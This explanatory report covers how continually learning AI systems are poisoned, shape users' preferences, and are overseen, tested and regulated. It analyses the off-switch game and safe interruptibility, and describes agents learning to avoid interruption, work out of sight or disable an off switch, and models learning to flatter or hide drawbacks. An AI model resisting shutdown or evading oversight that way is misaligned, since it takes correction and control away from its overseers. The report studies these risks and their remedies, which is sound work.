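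The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Invented facts did not appear at moderate volumes, and appeared in only 16% of answers when half of 10,000 examples were bad. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60% of the code the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, and commercial systems may have safeguards that these lacked.

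One defence is to judge users as well as their ratings. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a public chatbot, divides users into helpers and trolls. Trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, and methods that tracked each user's behaviour worked best. These methods helped a lot when half the users were trolls and did little harm when there were none. However, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a study of the same problem, notes that it did not test repeated rounds of learning, in which trolls could adapt. It also mentions having other users police trolls, as Wikipedia does with vandalism.

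Other defences filter or reweight the ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or gives less weight to the comparisons that would change training most if someone had reversed them. Some of these comparisons may be honest and unusually informative, so *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how many honest comparisons its method flags, as well as how many false ones it catches.

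Even an accurate filter for malicious ratings can remove more honest ratings than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ratings are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It removes 90 malicious ratings and 495 honest ones. The honest ones may come from people with uncommon needs, or from the first person to notice a new fault.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests combining ratings in ways that are harder to manipulate than an average. A median is a simple example. If nine people give an answer 2 out of 10 and a troll gives it 10, the average rises to 2.8 but the median stays at 2. The median would also stay at 2 if the tenth person were the only one who had understood the answer.

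### When the system shapes what people want

A system that learns from people's preferences may also change them. Suppose a listener chooses jazz over folk 55% of the time, and a music app responds by playing only jazz. If each week of listening moves that figure a tenth of the remaining way towards 100%, the listener will choose jazz 84% of the time after ten weeks. The app's predictions will have become more accurate, partly because it has changed the listener's taste. A listener who started with an equally slight preference for folk would have ended up choosing folk just as often.

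Williams and colleagues saw a version of this in another simulated setting. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and those who did it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers had built this enjoyment into the simulation and called it unrealistic, so the result shows only that training will teach a model to encourage harmful choices if those choices lead to better ratings.

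*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one were afterwards about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

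If a company trained on those ratings, the next version would flatter people more, and its users might become even more sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues tested only part of this loop, because they measured the effect of one conversation and did not retrain a model. The thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's 2025 update make it plausible that training on ratings increases flattery. It is still unknown whether people who get months of flattery come to want more of it. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version for several months, then comparing how they and other users rate the same answers.

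## Stopping, testing and regulating a system that keeps learning

Users' honest complaints could not keep Kongsilp's shopping models from collapsing, because software decided which reactions the models learned from. People can therefore correct a system without controlling it. To control it, someone must be able to stop it, overturn its decisions or keep a bad version from reaching users.

### Is a teacher also a supervisor?

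In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that companies and commentators call AI decision systems "human in the loop" to make them sound safe, often without explaining what the human can do. They accept that interactive machine learning has a real loop, because people's feedback goes back into the system. But they say learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight", and that such systems are nowhere near ready for decisions with serious consequences.

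Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and an employee marks the refusal as a mistake. If that mark is used only as a training example, the applicant still has no loan, and nobody knows whether the next version will treat a similar applicant differently. To oversee the program, the employee needs the power to grant the loan and enough time and information to know when to do so. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data law cover only decisions made "solely" by automated processing, which gives the bank a reason to have someone review each refusal in name only.

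The best reply to the objection is that one action can both control a system and teach it. A person who takes over a robot arm stops the bad movement at once, and the robot learns from the recording afterwards. But the takeover would stop the arm just as well if the robot learned nothing, so the objection is right about learning itself, although designers can combine learning with oversight. The claim about readiness is too strong for software, where Cursor's coding agent already learns from its users and edits commercial code, but it fits medical devices much better.

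Even a real veto doesn't guarantee better decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

### When a system learns from being stopped

Stopping a system is the simplest form of control, but a system that keeps learning can also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

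An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Leaving the interrupted runs out of the training data can introduce another bias, so Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a moment when a different policy, such as "stop moving", briefly replaces the robot's own. Whether this protects the robot's estimates depends on how it updates them. Two standard methods both move the old estimate for an action part of the way towards a target:

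Q-learning target = reward + discount factor × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + discount factor × value of the next action actually taken

Walking outside gives no reward, carrying a box once there gives 1, and being shut down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning's target for walking outside is always 0.9, because it is calculated from the best next action, carrying a box, even when the person prevents it. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, or 0.45 on average. Sorting is worth 0.6, so a robot that uses Q-learning goes out and one that uses Sarsa stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the formula with one the robot would have chosen, which brings the target back to about 0.9.

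HIL-SERL also calculates its targets from the robot's own next action. RLIF, by contrast, deliberately trains the robot to avoid whatever makes people take over. That works if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing the task better. An agent that could also avoid them by working out of sight, or by finishing before anyone reacts, might learn to do that instead.

The guarantee for Q-learning requires the robot to ignore some stop signals, because a robot that people always stop outdoors never learns the value of outdoor jobs. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys a signal with probability 1 − c ÷ log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps. A smaller constant makes it more obedient but slows its learning about the situations in which people stop it. The guarantee also holds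 only in the limit of endless practice, in settings simple enough for the robot to try everything repeatedly. For a dangerous machine, a switch that always works matters more than an unbiased estimate of a job's value.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH and most reinforcement learning for language models adjust the policy directly. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the harder case of several agents learning together. If a passenger keeps braking one self-driving car, the car behind detects only that the car ahead brakes often, and may learn to keep its distance.

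All this assumes that the robot's reward is already correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from the person who stops it. But people who teach a system usually interrupt it because it has misunderstood what they want. An agent that ignores those interruptions when learning avoids being biased by them, but it doesn't correct its misunderstanding.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the stop signal as information. In its model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but the robot is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

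Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other options are worth:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting for a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the person decides wrongly at rate e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones:

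waiting: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2 when e exceeds 40%. In general, if the robot estimates a probability p that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When p is above 50%, the robot should therefore wait only if the person's error rate is lower than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence in the action | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
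|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A robot that is certain it is right has no reason to defer to a person who might make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They also proved that a robot that is unsure whether it is right always gains by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide.

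The paper's own model of a fallible person is more realistic than a fixed error rate, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With one setting, the person decides wrongly 45% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but 12% when it is worth +10 or −10.

### Where the game falls short

Whether the robot lets a person switch it off depends on its estimate of that person's judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that underestimates adults' judgment would withhold the switch from them too.

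The robot's confidence in its own judgment matters just as much. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one -10 and a stopped one 0. The action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot estimates 95%, and the person deciding whether to stop it errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting for the person is worth 8.5, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting. Learning can make this worse, because feedback should make a robot more certain of what people want, and a system that has learned from polite or mistaken users may be certain of something they don't want.

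Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should make the robot's uncertainty match the facts. Making it as unsure as possible would leave it of little use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Even uncertainty that matches the facts may not be enough for the robot to keep its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for this when people are only partly rational, but not that it is sufficient.

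Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot could learn for certain from the person's diary whether the action is good, deciding alone afterwards would be worth 6, compared with 5 for waiting for the person who errs 10% of the time. The robot would then do better by disabling the switch before reading the diary. They leave this problem, and games with more than one round, to later research.

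The off-switch game clearly explains why a system that is sure of its objective might resist correction, but it is less useful as a guide to designing a system that accepts it. The robot in the game has the goal of benefiting the person, whereas developers usually train language models to score well on a reward, which may not give them that goal. An off switch should therefore work whether or not the system has a reason to leave it enabled.

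### Five controls that don't rely on the learner

A company can test every new version on a fixed set of cases that it never uses for training. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a system that does this for medical software and tried it on a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using test data from 4,067 patients. AEGIS rejects any version that detects fewer than 65% of cases. It also sends a version to clinicians for review if detection falls more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's 72.3%. One retrained version detected 70.2% and went to review. AEGIS approved the next version, which detected 69.7%, although the same rule seems to require a review.

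Comparing each version with the first one is still a good idea. If each version only had to come within one point of its predecessor, ten releases could lose ten points without failing a test. But a fixed test can't reveal a problem it doesn't contain, which is partly why OpenAI's checks missed sycophancy in 2025. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a test of 500 random cases has only a 39% chance of including at least one.

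Conditions can also change while the test stays the same, so AEGIS checks whether new patients' data differ from the old data and can raise an alarm about the version already in use. With real data from a second hospital, it detected the difference every time once it had about 500 patients. With smaller batches it missed some differences, so doctors might treat hundreds of people before an alarm. It also can't detect a change in how the same measurements relate to a patient's risk.

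The next step is a staged release, in which the company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else, much as Cursor did in its A/B test. This catches common problems that the tests missed. But if a version seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including anyone who is harmed. A short trial also doesn't reveal damage that develops slowly, or flattery that users enjoy.

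To help with faults that get through, the company logs which feedback went into each version, so that it can trace a change in behaviour to its source. If a fault first appeared in one of the last 16 versions, the company can find that version in four tests by testing the middle one of those remaining each time. Finding the responsible feedback is much harder, because a log can show that a version learned from 50,000 conversations but not which of them caused the fault. Keeping the conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. Written notes about a user are easier to trace, especially if each one has a source tag like those in Northwestern's Companions.

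A designer can also limit what learning may change, for example by freezing the main network and training only an adapter. But small permitted changes can add up. Suppose Graham's mail filter could raise each word's odds of being junk by at most 10% a day. Because the filter multiplies the odds of fifteen words, a message's odds could rise more than fourfold in a day. Limits on behaviour, such as Mozilla's rule that the filter may not junk mail from trusted senders, are easier to check, but they cover only the dangers someone foresaw. A tight limit can also block a correction that users need.

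Rollback, the last resort, puts an earlier version back into service, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Rollback can't undo advice that people have already followed or restore files that an agent has deleted, and it discards useful learning along with the faults. If the company retrains on the same feedback, the fault may return. Sometimes the earlier version is also unfit for use. When Afdideh and colleagues fed AEGIS badly corrupted data, it rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the current one. A hospital in that position needs a way to work without the software.

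### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with oversight and learning separately, as Wilson and colleagues' objection suggests it should. These rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar, so the ability to send feedback would not be enough.

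Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. For example, a recruitment program that rejects everyone from one college collects no evidence that any of them would have done well. If it trains on the careers of the people it accepted, its original bias can survive every update.

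According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. "It will improve with use" is surely too vague, but a developer can't list everything that future users will teach the system.

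These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed many of them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, which include medical devices.

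Articles 14 and 15 follow these dates. Article 43 is not in the postponed sections, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. It therefore has little to apply to before the end of 2027.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

American law already lets manufacturers of medical devices plan changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

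1. a description of each planned change
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing it
3. an assessment of its effects, including the benefits and risks.

This guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to submit a plan. It can cover devices that update themselves automatically, which the FDA's 2024 version calls "continuous learning". FDA staff said in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that automatic changes are more complex and that clear boundaries on them may help. They also want manufacturers to compare every changed version with the original device, which guards against the gradual decline described above.

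One of their examples is an imaging device that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make the device faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the device on new images, makes it 20% faster and shows that it is as accurate as before, so the new version can be released without asking the FDA. If the manufacturer also wants doctors to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new review, because the plan did not include that change.

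The method is stricter than anything Cursor does, but slower and further from interactive machine learning. A doctor who corrects the device may never see what the correction changed, and doctors may not notice that the device has changed at all. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that among authorised plans that explained how manufacturers would notify users, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, and only 33% used an on-screen message. Afdideh and colleagues point out that gradual deterioration does not count as an adverse event in the FDA's reporting system, so manufacturers have to look for it themselves.

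### How many devices learn in use?

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Afdideh and colleagues write that such devices are generally "locked", meaning they do not change by themselves once on the market. In a study described by Eglovitch, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan.

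A device can have a plan for updates without learning from its users. Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Fibresolve's developers retrained it, tested it on separate patients against targets set in advance, and then updated the locked device. A doctor's correction could at most have supplied data for the updated version.

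There appears to be no published count of medical devices that learn while doctors use them. At most about 43 of the devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 could make significant changes to themselves without a new review, and the true number is probably far lower. China should have no devices that learn in use, since *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the country's regulator does not allow them.
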